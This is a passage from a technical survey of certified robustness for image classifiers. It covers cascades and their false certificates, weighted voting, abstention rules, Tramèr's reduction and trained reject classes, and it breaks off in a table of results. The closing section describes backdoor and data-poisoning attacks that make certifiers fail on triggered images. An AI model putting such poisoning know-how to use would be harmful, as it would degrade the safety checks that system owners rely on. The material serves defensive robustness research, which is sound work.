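In the first row, the best member alone had a sound certified accuracy of 95.54%. The cascade appeared to add 0.79 points to that, but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%.

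Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, though this was true of only 7 of the 15 cascades they tested, all 7 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack was above its best member's certified accuracy. That does not show that those cascades are more robust, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

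### Why the attack did less damage on CIFAR-10

The number of members does not explain the difference. At the ℓ2 radii in the table, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 cascades each had six members, but 44.72% of the certificates were false on MNIST and 2.70% on CIFAR-10. Other results from Mangal and colleagues suggest two causes.

One factor is that the later members were trained on the images left over by earlier ones. On MNIST at 0.1, the first network certifies about 95% of the images, so the others learn from a small and unusual remainder and are not trained to do well on ordinary digits. When the six members of the cascade in the first row vote with equal weights, their accuracy is 61.68%, compared with 98.96% for the best member, and a sound vote certifies only 0.01% of the images correctly. An attacker who removes the first member's certificate therefore often gets a wrong answer from a later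 one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the first member of the small cascade leaves about half of the images to the others. An equal vote still certifies 18.58% of the images correctly, so the members have more in common.

The other cause is the size of the attack. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 76 of its 255 steps, while the CIFAR-10 radii allow 2 or 8. An image would be safe if the first member's answer provably stayed constant, and its certificate intact, out to 2ε. For ε = 0.3 this is nearly impossible, because a uniform grey image lies within 0.5 of every digit. Every certificate of radius 0.6 would cover that grey image, so a sound certifier can issue such certificates for only one class. This would explain why a three-member cascade of large networks at ε = 0.3 had 85.27% false certificates even though its members overlapped much more than those at 0.1.

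The evidence for both explanations is indirect. Mangal and colleagues also trained sets of three networks on all the training images. Attacking cascades of those networks would separate the effect of training from the effect of the radius.

### Weighted voting

Mangal and colleagues propose voting as a sound replacement for cascades. Each member has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the system returns the class with the most weight behind it. Let V(y) be the total weight of the members that have a certificate for y, and U the total weight of those that have no certificate. The vote certifies y if

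V(y) > U + V(c) for every other class c.

Within the ball, the members counted in V(y) keep returning y. Only members without a certificate can change their answers, and the condition ensures that y still wins even in the worst case, where all of them switch to the same rival c.

Weighted voting does not help combine one certified model with one accurate model. Let C have weight w, and let A, which has no certificates, have weight 1 − w. The vote can certify C's class only if w > 1 − w, that is, if w exceeds one half, but then C decides every vote and A never affects the answer. If w is below one half, A decides every vote and the system certifies nothing. It also certifies nothing at exactly one half, because the inequality is strict. Mixing avoids this problem because it uses the models' probabilities, so A can determine the answer where C has low confidence.

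With more certified members, voting can in principle certify more images than any single member, but it has not done so in practice. Mangal and colleagues learned the best weights for the 15 published cascades. In 14 of them, one member received more than 99% of the weight, so the vote essentially reproduced that member's output. The networks trained on all the images were too similar for voting to help. On MNIST at 0.1, an equal vote of three such networks had a certified accuracy of 95.56%, compared with 95.61% for the best one alone.

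### Claiming ε only with a certificate for 2ε

A cascade of C and A can be made sound without a vote. C still makes the prediction wherever it has a certificate of radius ε, but the system certifies a radius of ε only where C has a certificate of radius 2ε.

Let x be such an input, and let x′ be any point within ε of it. By the triangle inequality, every point within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x, so C's answer is constant in the ball of radius ε around x′ and is the same class as at x. If the certifier can prove this constancy for every such x′, then C has the certificate it needs at each one, and the selector chooses C throughout the ball of radius ε around x. The cascade's answer is therefore constant in that ball.

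The switch and the claim need not use the same radius. Let R(x) be C's certified radius, and suppose that it falls by at most the distance the input moves. If C answers whenever R(x) is at least t, the cascade's answer is constant within

R(x) − t.

In the earlier example, where C's radius is 0.49 and the threshold t is 0.3, the cascade can certify a radius of 0.19 rather than 0.3. Lowering t allows larger certified radii but sends more images to C, including images that A would classify better. The repaired cascade is therefore an ordinary routed composite whose selector is a threshold on C's radius.

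The loss in certified accuracy depends on how many certificates extend well beyond ε. If C is the smoothed ImageNet model from ACES and the cascade switches at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it would appear to certify 48.8% of images correctly at that radius. Ignoring sampling error, the 2ε rule would support only 42.2%, the model's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0.

If the cascade has two certified members, answers from M₂ need a different calculation, because the cascade's answer can change if M₁ gains a certificate nearby. Suppose that at x, M₁ predicts another class with a radius R₁ below the switching radius t, and M₂, the last member, has a radius of R₂. M₁'s radius cannot reach t at any point closer to x than t − R₁, so the cascade is constant within any distance smaller than both t − R₁ and R₂. In the one-dimensional example, M₁ has a radius of 0.08 at 0.50 and t is 0.1, so t − R₁ is 0.02,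 which is exactly the distance to the cascade's boundary at 0.52.

### Which certifiers support the 2ε rule

The argument needs a certifier whose success on a large ball implies success on every smaller ball inside it. Soundness alone does not ensure this, since a sound certifier may fail to prove a true statement.

Interval bounds have the property. If every input range at x′ lies inside the corresponding range at x, the same is true of the ranges after every layer. So if the bounds separate the winning class from the others on the ball of radius 2ε around x, they also separate them on the ball of radius ε around x′.

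Exact smoothing radii and margin-based radii computed from a global Lipschitz constant also have this property, because both fall by at most the distance the input moves.

A certifier whose linear relaxations adapt to the ball can give a worse bound for a smaller ball. The certifier of Wong and colleagues is one example. If a neuron's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the certifier replaces max(0, z) with the region between two parallel lines, the lower of which is λz with λ = u/(u − l). This slope depends on the range, so a smaller range can give a worse bound.

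Suppose C's margin is max(0, z) − 0.25z + 0.02, where z = x − 0.5. The true margin is at least 0.02 everywhere. Let ε = 0.1:

- **At x = 0.4 with radius 0.2**, z ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so λ = 0.25. The lower bound on the margin is 0.25z − 0.25z + 0.02 = 0.02. This is positive, and certification succeeds.
- **At x′ = 0.5 with radius 0.1**, z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so λ = 0.5. The lower bound is 0.25z + 0.02, which falls to −0.005 at z = −0.1. Certification fails.

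The ball around x′ lies inside the ball around x, but C has a certificate only for the larger ball. A cascade would therefore pass x′ to A, and the claimed radius of 0.1 at x could be false. A verifier that uses the full set of linear constraints for each neuron, instead of a single lower line, avoids this problem if its solver finds the exact optimum. With a time limit, the problem can return because the solver may finish at x but run out of time at x′.

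Radii estimated by sampling need some extra margin. Suppose σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5, and C has an exact smoothing radius of 1.0 at x. At some x′ within 0.5 of x, the exact radius may be only 0.5, which corresponds to a probability p of 0.841. Because the sampling procedure uses a lower confidence bound, it confirms a radius of 0.5 only if about 84.5% of the copies agree, given 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. At x′ this would happen in about one run in a thousand, and A would answer in the rest.

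Requiring a radius of about 1.015 at x, instead of 1.0, would reverse these odds. C would then fail the test at x′ in at most about one run in a thousand. But each submission uses fresh noise, so an attacker who submits the same image many times will occasionally have it sent to A.

### A smoothed cascade with a valid certificate

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) proposes a cascade whose certificate accounts for the earlier members. The members are smoothed classifiers with different noise levels. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the same two networks work at every noise level. The cascade starts with the highest level and returns that member's class if that class's share of the votes exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it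 abstains if no member passes the threshold.

Suppose the member with noise level σₖ answers y. Let p be a lower bound on its probability for y, and let q be an upper bound on the probability that an earlier member, with noise level σⱼ, gives to another class c. For a threshold of one half, the cascade's certified radius is the smaller of

σₖΦ⁻¹(p) and the minimum of σⱼΦ⁻¹(1 − q) over all earlier members and all classes c ≠ y.

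Within the first distance, the answering member still gives y more than half of its votes. Within the second distance, no earlier member can give more than half of its votes to another class. An earlier member might begin to return y, but the answer would still be y.

For example, suppose the first member uses σ = 1.0 and the second uses σ = 0.25. The second returns "cat" with a probability of at least 0.99, which alone gives a radius of 0.58. If the first member's probability for "dog" may be as high as 0.45, the cascade's radius is only 0.13. If its probability for every class other than "cat" is at most 0.2, the second distance is 0.84 and the cascade's radius stays at 0.58. A useful early member must therefore spread its votes widely when it cannot recognise an image, and Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model to encourage this. With both changes, one model's natural accuracy rose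 from 30.6% to 72.5%, and its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 rose from 12.6% to 14.1%.

The same reasoning applies to a smoothed C followed by an accurate A. If C answers whenever one class has more than half of the votes, it keeps its full radius, because the same class has a majority everywhere within that radius. This is the rule R(x) − t with t = 0. But A then answers only where C has no majority class, so it cannot correct any mistake that C makes with even a narrow majority. Raising the threshold to p₀ gives A more images but shrinks the first distance to σₖ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)).

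### The theoretical cascade of Blum and colleagues

The 2ε condition also appears in work that predates the critique. Blum, Montasser and colleagues asked in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) whether a training method that produces robust answers on only a small share β of inputs can be used to build a classifier that is robust on nearly all of them. They construct a cascade in which each member answers at an input z only if the class it predicts is constant within γ of z, and each new member learns from the inputs on which no earlier member is robust within 2γ.

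The theorem guarantees robustness at radius γ only if each member is robust at 2γ on a fraction β of the inputs it learns from. Reducing the error under attack to η takes ln(2/η)/β members, each with a natural error of at most βη/2. If β and η are both 10%, that means 30 members, each wrong on at most 0.5% of unmodified inputs from its own part of the data. Few image classifiers outside MNIST are that accurate. The theorem also assumes an exact test of whether a member's class is constant in the ball around an input.

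Mangal and colleagues cite this work and that of Wong and colleagues as examples of unsound cascading. Their counterexample applies if someone treats each answer of such a cascade as a certificate. But it does not refute the theorem, which limits the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error and does not certify individual answers. A member that answers at an altered input z gives the class it would have given the original x. So if two members give different answers near x, they also disagree at x, and at least one of them is wrong on an unmodified input. The theorem assumes such errors are rare, whereas a certificate must hold whether or not any member is right.

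Blum and colleagues also prove that robustness at γ is not enough in general when β is one half or less. In their example, pairs of inputs with different labels share one altered version. A member can classify every original correctly and label the altered versions at random, which makes it robust at γ on half of the inputs. But no learner can reduce the error under attack below one half, because the training data contain no information about the altered versions.

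They therefore advise training each network for radius 2γ and removing only the images on which it is robust at 2γ. Wong and colleagues used a single radius for training, for filtering and for the robustness they claimed. Neither group appears to have published a direct reply to the critique. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) repeats the boosting result and the claim that the larger perturbation set is necessary.

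### Several verifiers for one model

A cascade of verifiers does not have the same flaw, despite the similar name. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) keep one network fixed and try several methods of certifying it, in order of increasing compute. The input gets a certificate as soon as one method succeeds. This is sound if each method is, because success by any of them proves the same statement about the same classifier. The network's answer at x, or anywhere else in the ball, does not depend on which method succeeds.

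The certified images are the union of those that the separate methods certify, so adding a method can never reduce certified accuracy. Maleki and colleagues combined a fast linear relaxation with a much slower semidefinite one, which also bounds products of neuron values. They tested the combination on two small MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1:

| Network's training | Linear alone | Semidefinite alone | Both | Time per image, semidefinite alone | Time per image, both |
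|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for a gradient-based bound | 42% | 88% | 88% | 329 min | 191 min |
| for the linear relaxation | 82% | 88% | 88% | 329 min | 59 min |

PGD succeeded on 12% of the images for the network in the second row, so its robust accuracy on the test images is at most 88%. The certified lower bound is also 88%, so this is its true robust accuracy on those images. In another test, the slow method alone certified 22% of the images and the combination certified 36%, because the slow solver failed to converge on some images that the fast method could handle.

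Certified radii can be combined in the same way. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) takes the largest of the radii that several certification formulas give for a single model. The largest radius is valid if all of them are, but radii estimated by sampling need a correction for the number of separate tests.

A composite can use several verifiers to certify C and a selector. But if the success of any verifier decides whether C or A answers, the system is again a cascade of models and needs the 2ε rule. The combination supports that rule if each verifier does, because whichever verifier succeeds on the ball of radius 2ε then also succeeds on every ball of radius ε inside it.

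## Abstaining instead of handing over to the accurate model

A cascade can issue false certificates because the accurate model A answers wherever the certified model C has no certificate. If the system returns no class at those inputs, an attacker who removes C's certificate gets a refusal instead of A's answer. The system then needs no separate proof about a selector. But it loses A's correct answers, which are usually the reason for building a composite, and someone has to handle the refused inputs. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) suggests, for example, that a classifier for medical diagnosis could handle the easy cases and pass the difficult ones to a person.

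### The success rule and coverage

Write ⊥ for a refusal. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an image x with true class y as a success at radius ε if

F(x) = y, and F(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ in the ball.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that the system classifies correctly when unmodified and either classifies correctly or refuses under every allowed alteration. Refusing an unmodified image counts as an error, because otherwise a system that refused everything would have a perfect score.

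For a system that may refuse to answer, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) points out that a limit on risk is not enough without a guarantee of coverage, since a system can keep its risk low by rarely answering.

Suppose C classifies 700 of 1,000 unmodified images correctly. It has certificates of radius ε for 450 of these and for 30 of the 300 it misclassifies. A system that answers only when C has a certificate has a coverage of 48%, and 93.75% of its answers are correct. Its natural accuracy is 45%, compared with 70% for C without refusals.

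### Three meanings of abstention

Researchers use "abstain" for different events. In the simplest case, C has an answer but the certifier cannot prove it stable at the required radius, so the system withholds it. A smoothed classifier may also abstain because its sampled votes are too close to identify a winner, and sampling more noisy copies of the input may resolve this.

A trained reject class is an extra output of the network with its own score. The network rejects an input when this score is the highest. Rejection is therefore a prediction, and a certifier can prove properties of it as it can for any other class.

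### Answering only with a certificate

A system can return C(x′) if C has a certificate of radius ε at the received image x′, and abstain (return ⊥) otherwise. If x′ is within ε of the original image x, any class the system returns equals C(x), by the same argument as for flagged answers. So if C classifies x correctly, an attacker limited to changes of at most ε cannot make the system return a wrong class.

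This holds even where C has no certificate at x. In the example with 1,000 images, it covers all 700 that C classifies correctly, including the 250 that the system refuses when they are unaltered. The share of images with a wrong answer therefore cannot exceed C's natural error of 30% under any attack within ε. The 300 images that C misclassifies have no such protection, and an attacker may be able to move one of the 270 that the system refuses to a point where C has a certificate for the same wrong class.

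A classifier that abstains when it cannot certify its answer refuses many unmodified images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the certified CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues would refuse 14.13% of all images despite classifying them correctly. At 8/255, it would refuse 17.85%, a third of the images it classifies correctly. An adversarially trained network with a certified accuracy near zero would refuse almost every image.

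*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a system for existing classifiers that provably refuses every adversarial example within an ℓ2 limit, but also refuses some clean images. An earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues instead guarantees that every image it flags is adversarial, but it misses some adversarial examples. Which guarantee is more useful depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.

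### Certifying only half the radius

The system can answer more often if it requires a certified radius of ε/2 instead of ε. Suppose it answers two inputs, x and x′, that are at most ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so it lies in both certified balls, and C must return the same class at all three points. An attacker who changes an input by at most ε can therefore make the system abstain but cannot make it give a different answer.

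*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) calls this property global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the system abstains on at least one of them.

Every image that C classifies correctly with a certificate of radius ε/2 is therefore a success at radius ε under Tramèr's rule. Ignoring sampling error, if the smoothed ImageNet model in ACES refuses to classify images with a certified ℓ2 radius below 0.5, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 48.8% against changes of up to 1.0. Without refusals, it guarantees 42.2% accuracy against changes of that size.

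Requiring only half the radius weakens the protection of refused images. Suppose C returns "cat" below 0.50 and "dog" above it, ε is 0.1, and a picture of a cat lies at 0.48. The system refuses inputs within 0.05 of the boundary, including this one, but an attacker can move the picture to 0.56, where the system answers "dog". With the full radius, the system would refuse everything within 0.1 of the boundary. The attacker could move the picture only as far as 0.58, where the system would still refuse it.

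Leino and colleagues build the refusal into the network as an extra class. If class j has the highest score, the score of ⊥ is

maximum over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε,

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. This is what the strongest rival would need to overcome if its own score rose as far as possible within ε and the winner's fell as far as possible. With scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and constants of 1, ⊥ has a score of 2.0 at ε = 0.3, so the network answers. At ε = 0.4 the score is 2.2, and the network refuses. A tighter version uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores.

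The network computes the score for ⊥ from the other classes' scores, without separate weights, so choosing ⊥ means only that there is no certificate. The extra class helps in training, where Leino and colleagues label ⊥ as never correct so that an ordinary classification loss penalizes every image the network cannot certify. They got even better results with a loss that balances correct answers against certified ones. On MNIST, certified accuracy reached 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, compared with 43.52% for the best member of one cascade that Mangal and colleagues attacked at this radius. By the halfway argument, those 63% of digits also count as successes at a radius of 3.16 if the network abstains on the rest.

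The same global Lipschitz constants apply to every image. Local constants, computed separately around each image, could be smaller. But Leino and colleagues prove that if a network certifies a finite set of images with local constants, some network can certify the same images with global constants. Training may not find that network, however.

### Training a reject class

A reject class with its own weights can learn which inputs to refuse. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, trained a classifier and a reject class together and extended interval bound propagation to certify the result. The certifier has to prove that at every point in the ball, the true class y or the reject class a has the highest score. For each wrong class k, this means

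max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0 throughout the ball,

where z denotes the scores.

Proving that y always beats k, or that a always beats k, would be enough but is often impossible. A good network may return y near the original image and switch to a further out. The certifier therefore uses a weighted average of the two leads. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so it is enough to find a weight η between 0 and 1 for which

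η(z_y − z_k) + (1 − η)(z_a − z_k) ≥ 0 throughout the ball.

This average is a linear function of the neurons in the last hidden layer, so interval bounds on those neurons give its lowest value directly.

For example, suppose one neuron t ranges from 0 to 2, y leads k by 1.2 − t, and a leads k by t − 0.8. Each lead can fall to −0.8, so neither y nor a provably beats k on its own. With η = ½, the average of the two leads is 0.2 for every t. At least one lead is therefore always 0.2 or more, so k can never win.

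The training loss has three terms, as Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out:

L = L_robust + λ₁·L_abstain + λ₂·L_natural.

L_natural is the usual classification loss on unmodified images. L_robust is the largest loss for the true class y over all images in the ball, ignoring the option to abstain. L_abstain takes the smaller of the loss for y and the loss for the abstain class a on each image in the ball, then the largest of these values over the ball. Training replaces both maxima with upper limits computed from interval bounds.

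On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report a natural accuracy of 44.4% and a provable robust accuracy of 36.37% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. At 16/255, these fall to 33.63% and 32.08%. The 2026 network of Melis and colleagues nearly matches the robust accuracy at 8/255 without refusing any inputs, with a certified accuracy of 35.84% and a natural accuracy of 53.69%. If it refused whenever it had no certificate at 8/255, the halfway argument would give it a robust accuracy with detection of at least 35.84% at 16/255, compared with 32.08% for the trained reject class.

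However, a trained reject class takes much less computation to use. Developers run the certifier on test images before deployment, and the deployed network only has to pick its highest score. A system that abstains whenever it lacks a certificate has to run the certifier on every incoming image. But a user of the trained reject class learns less from an individual answer. The certificates put an upper bound on how many of the original test images an attacker can turn into wrong answers, but the user cannot tell from them whether the answer at x′ matches the one at x.

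### Several reject classes

Adversarial examples may be too varied for one reject class to capture. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore used several, and refused an input if any of them scored highest. The certificate works as before, with one weight for the true class and one for each reject class. The weights add up to 1.

An additional layer could merge a network's reject classes into one by taking their maximum. The deeper network would give the same answers, but interval bounds widen with every layer. On 400 artificial data points, the certifier verified 14 with the help of two reject classes and failed on 13. For a network with an additional layer and one reject class, it verified 8 through that class and failed on 21.

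In shallow CIFAR-10 networks, performance improved with up to four reject classes and then declined, and it was worse with ten than with one. Several classes had learned to capture the same adversarial examples, which Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy. They added a penalty for any reject class whose average weight in the certificates is too small. With the penalty, performance was nearly the same for any number of reject classes from 4 to 20.

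Their comparison of deep networks at 8/255 gives these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Natural | Robust, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| interval bounds, no reject class | 49.49 | 34.77 |
| one reject class | 44.40 | 36.37 |
| several reject classes | 43.56 | 39.71 |

The robust accuracy figures are hard to compare. Baharlouei and colleagues present them as results under a PGD attack, but their figure for one reject class is identical to the provable accuracy that Sheikholeslami and colleagues report. If the other figures are empirical, part of the 3.34-point lead of several reject classes over one may come from comparing accuracy under attack with provable accuracy.

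### Tramèr's reduction

The halfway argument gives a system with refusals twice the radius of the classifier inside it. Tramèr proves that refusals cannot do much better than this. From any system D that may refuse, he constructs a classifier that never refuses and has at least the same robust accuracy at half the radius. For a received image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a class, return that class.
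2. If D refuses, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input that D answers, and return the class D gives there.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose D succeeds on x at radius ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search must find an input that D answers, because x itself is one and lies in the search ball. Every point in the search ball is within ε of x, so D either returns the true class there or abstains. The class D returns for the input the search finds is therefore correct.

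Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reverse construction is the half-radius rule. It turns a classifier with a given robust accuracy at ε/2 into a system with at least the same robust accuracy with detection at ε, by refusing every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. This usually lowers natural accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Checking for such a point exactly is slow, so a certifier is the practical substitute, though it causes extra refusals.

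The reduction can be used to test claims of large gains. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with refusals on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% at 4/255 exists. The best known classifier had about 79% at that radius when Tramèr's paper appeared. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors without certificates, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Another claim allowed changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

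Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of them, which supports Tramèr's suspicion, although the reduction doesn't prove any particular claim false.

Results for certified systems closely match the factor of two. A classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 implies a system with refusals that has the same accuracy at 8/255, and the reject class of Sheikholeslami and colleagues came within 3 points of that. At twice these radii, the implied accuracy was 33% and the reject class reached 32%. Tramèr considers this comparison less meaningful than the one for empirical defences, because unlimited computation obviously helps with certification by making it possible to check every point in the ball.

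The main gap in the argument is that it assumes unlimited computation. The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so an efficient system that abstains might exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr doubts that computation is what limits robustness, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. This suggests that the limit is a lack of data, and the reduction needs no additional data.

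The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a block of pixels that the attacker can change freely) does not satisfy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines certified detection for patches separately. A developer certifies a clean image by proving that every harmful patched version of it would trigger a warning.

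More important for composites, the reduction counts refusing a clean image as an error and doesn't limit how reliable the remaining answers can be. In the example with 1,000 images, refusing raises the share of answers that are correct from 70% to 93.75%, although the system's score under Tramèr's rule is lower than C's natural accuracy. This trade-off may be worthwhile where a person can easily take over the refused cases.

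### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A digit classifier given a letter has no correct class to return. *Classification with Reject Option* calls refusing such an input novelty rejection, and uses ambiguity rejection for refusing an input that could belong to more than one class. Neural networks often assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs, and an attacker can raise that confidence further with small changes to the input.

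Earlier certified detectors used interval bounds to limit the confidence of the whole classifier around unfamiliar images. The bounds were useful only for fairly shallow networks, with an accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues instead joined a separate certified detector to a standard classifier in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021). If q(x) is the detector's probability that x is familiar, pₖ(x) is the accurate model's probability for class k, and there are K classes, the composite gives class k the probability

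q(x)·pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

If an input is certainly unfamiliar, the composite assigns every class the same probability. Since pₖ is at most 1, the highest class probability is at most q + (1 − q)/K. If there are ten classes and interval bounds show that q stays below 0.1 throughout a ball, the composite's confidence stays below 0.19 there. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5 therefore provably abstains on every input in the ball.

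The certificate covers only the detector, so the accurate model can be as large as the designer likes. This design certifies the refusals and not the answers, the reverse of the other designs for refusal. An attacker who alters a familiar image can still fool the accurate model while q remains high. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left such images out, reasoning that a slightly changed photograph of a known object may still be familiar.

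### Guarantees that hold on average

Refusing without a certificate is slow if each certificate needs thousands of network runs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a cheap test and limit how often the test wrongly approves an answer. In the standard version, called ProxC, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and note which ones fail.
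2. Add noise once to each calibration image and record the model's confidence on the noisy copy.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that sufficiently few of the failed images pass.
4. For each new image, add noise once and approve the answer if the confidence exceeds the threshold. Otherwise abstain.

The method aims to limit to 5% the share of images on which an attacker can obtain an approved answer that differs from the original. The threshold has to be stricter than 5% on the calibration images, because an attacker can make an image more likely to pass. The smoothing theorem gives a permitted rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) for an ℓ2 change of size r. With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The last rate is less than one image in a calibration set of 500, which would explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues give no ProxC result at that radius.

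The ImageNet results for a ResNet-50, in percent of all images, were:

| Radius | Smoothing, approved | Smoothing, approved and correct | ProxC, approved | ProxC, approved and correct | ProxC, false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 56.11 | 48.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 46.29 | 41.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 29.01 | 28.04 | 0.26 |

Choosing the class still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so an image needs 51 network runs instead of 2,000. The test can also run first, with the full certificate computed only for images that fail it. At a radius of 0.14, this two-stage method averaged 829 runs per image and approved 72.35% of images. That is more than smoothing alone approves, because some of the approvals are false.

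The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, not of approved answers. At a radius of 0.5, the system approves 29% of images, so false approvals at the limit would make up 17% of its approved answers. The measured share was under 1%. The limit applies to the average over images and possible calibration sets, so the rate for one class of images can be higher.

The guarantee therefore covers a weaker attacker than a sound certificate does. It assumes that the original images come from the same source as the calibration images and that the attacker only alters the originals. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on those where the quick test fails.

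### Counting refusals

Tramèr's rule counts refusals against the classifier only on natural inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) uses the same convention for a learner that receives a stream of examples, some inserted by an attacker. Mistakes always count, but refusals count only on examples the attacker did not insert. The learner never finds out which examples were inserted, so it cannot refuse every suspicious one without risking a penalty. Edelman and Goel prove that even for some very simple problems, the total number of errors over T rounds must grow like √T if the learner doesn't know the distribution of natural examples.

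Many reports on detectors give the rates of false alarms and missed attacks separately. Tramèr adds both to the natural error. One detector had a natural error of 5%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a missed attack rate of 19%, so its robust accuracy with detection was at least 56% against the attacks tried. The true accuracy may be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if it fails in two ways.

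An attack's success rate alone can make a network that refuses inputs look more robust than it is. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, Baharlouei and colleagues report a natural error of 4.97% and a PGD success rate of 3.91%. Under Tramèr's rule, the error under attack can't be lower than the natural error, so the success rate must leave out some images that the network refused or misclassified before the attack. Including those images puts the error under this attack between 4.97% and 8.88%. For the network with one reject class, the error is between 4.74% and 8.89%, so these figures do not show which network is better.

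Whether to let a classifier abstain depends on what an experiment measures. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, used smoothed classifiers to limit what an answer reveals about the input. When they reported certified radii, they counted every inconclusive vote as an abstention, since hiding these would overstate the guarantee. They made the classifier always return a class when measuring the success of attacks, so that an attack could not fail only because the classifier abstained.

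Coverage under attack needs to be measured separately, because Tramèr's rule gives a perfect score to a system that refuses every altered image. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) includes coverage under attack in its training objective, which minimizes the risk on attacked images at a target level of coverage, but it provides no certificates. With certificates, the 2ε rule for cascades gives a guaranteed figure. If the smoothed ImageNet model from ACES refuses below a radius of 0.5, then, again ignoring sampling error, it is guaranteed to keep answering correctly under changes of up to 0.5 for only 42.2% of images.

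## Attacks on the selector and certificates for many-expert routers

An attacker who cannot change a certified answer can still get an input routed to the accurate model, make the system refuse it, or alter it by more than the certified radius and obtain a certificate for the wrong class. A network with many experts has more routes to attack and to certify.

### Moving an input to the accurate model

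If the accurate model A had only standard training, an image's main protection in a routed composite is the selector S. When S is certified, an attacker cannot switch an image to A if S provably keeps choosing the certified model C. In the ImageNet experiments with ACES at θ = 0.1, the selector sent 45.0% of the images to C and provably kept 31.8% there under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, so an attacker may be able to move up to 13.2% away from C. Most of the exposure at this threshold comes from the 55.0% of images that did not go to C even without an attack, because the attacker can target A on nearly all of them without changing the route. Raising θ to 0.3 reduces the share that did not go to C to 22.0%, while the share that an attacker may be able to move grows slightly to 15.2%.

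In a cascade, the attacker tries to remove C's certificate, as CasA does. In a mixture with a variable weight, the attacker tries to lower the certified model's weight.

### Forcing refusals and costly fallbacks

If a system refuses uncertified inputs instead of handing them to A, an attacker can try to cause refusals. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), which first appeared as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, studied attackers who interfere with training. They plant a backdoor meant to make certification fail only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner of the image.

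In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network, for example as its supplier, and adds an objective that stops the certifier from proving anything about images with the trigger. In the indirect attack, the attacker can only add data to the victim's training set. The added images carry the trigger and have random labels, so the network cannot learn a stable answer for them.

The table gives MNIST results in percent. "Certified" is the share of images on which the answer is provably constant, whether or not it is correct.

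| Attack | Victim's training | ℓ∞ radius | Certified without trigger | Certified with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct, preserving accuracy | none, attacker trains | 0.03 | 95.7 | 7.8 |
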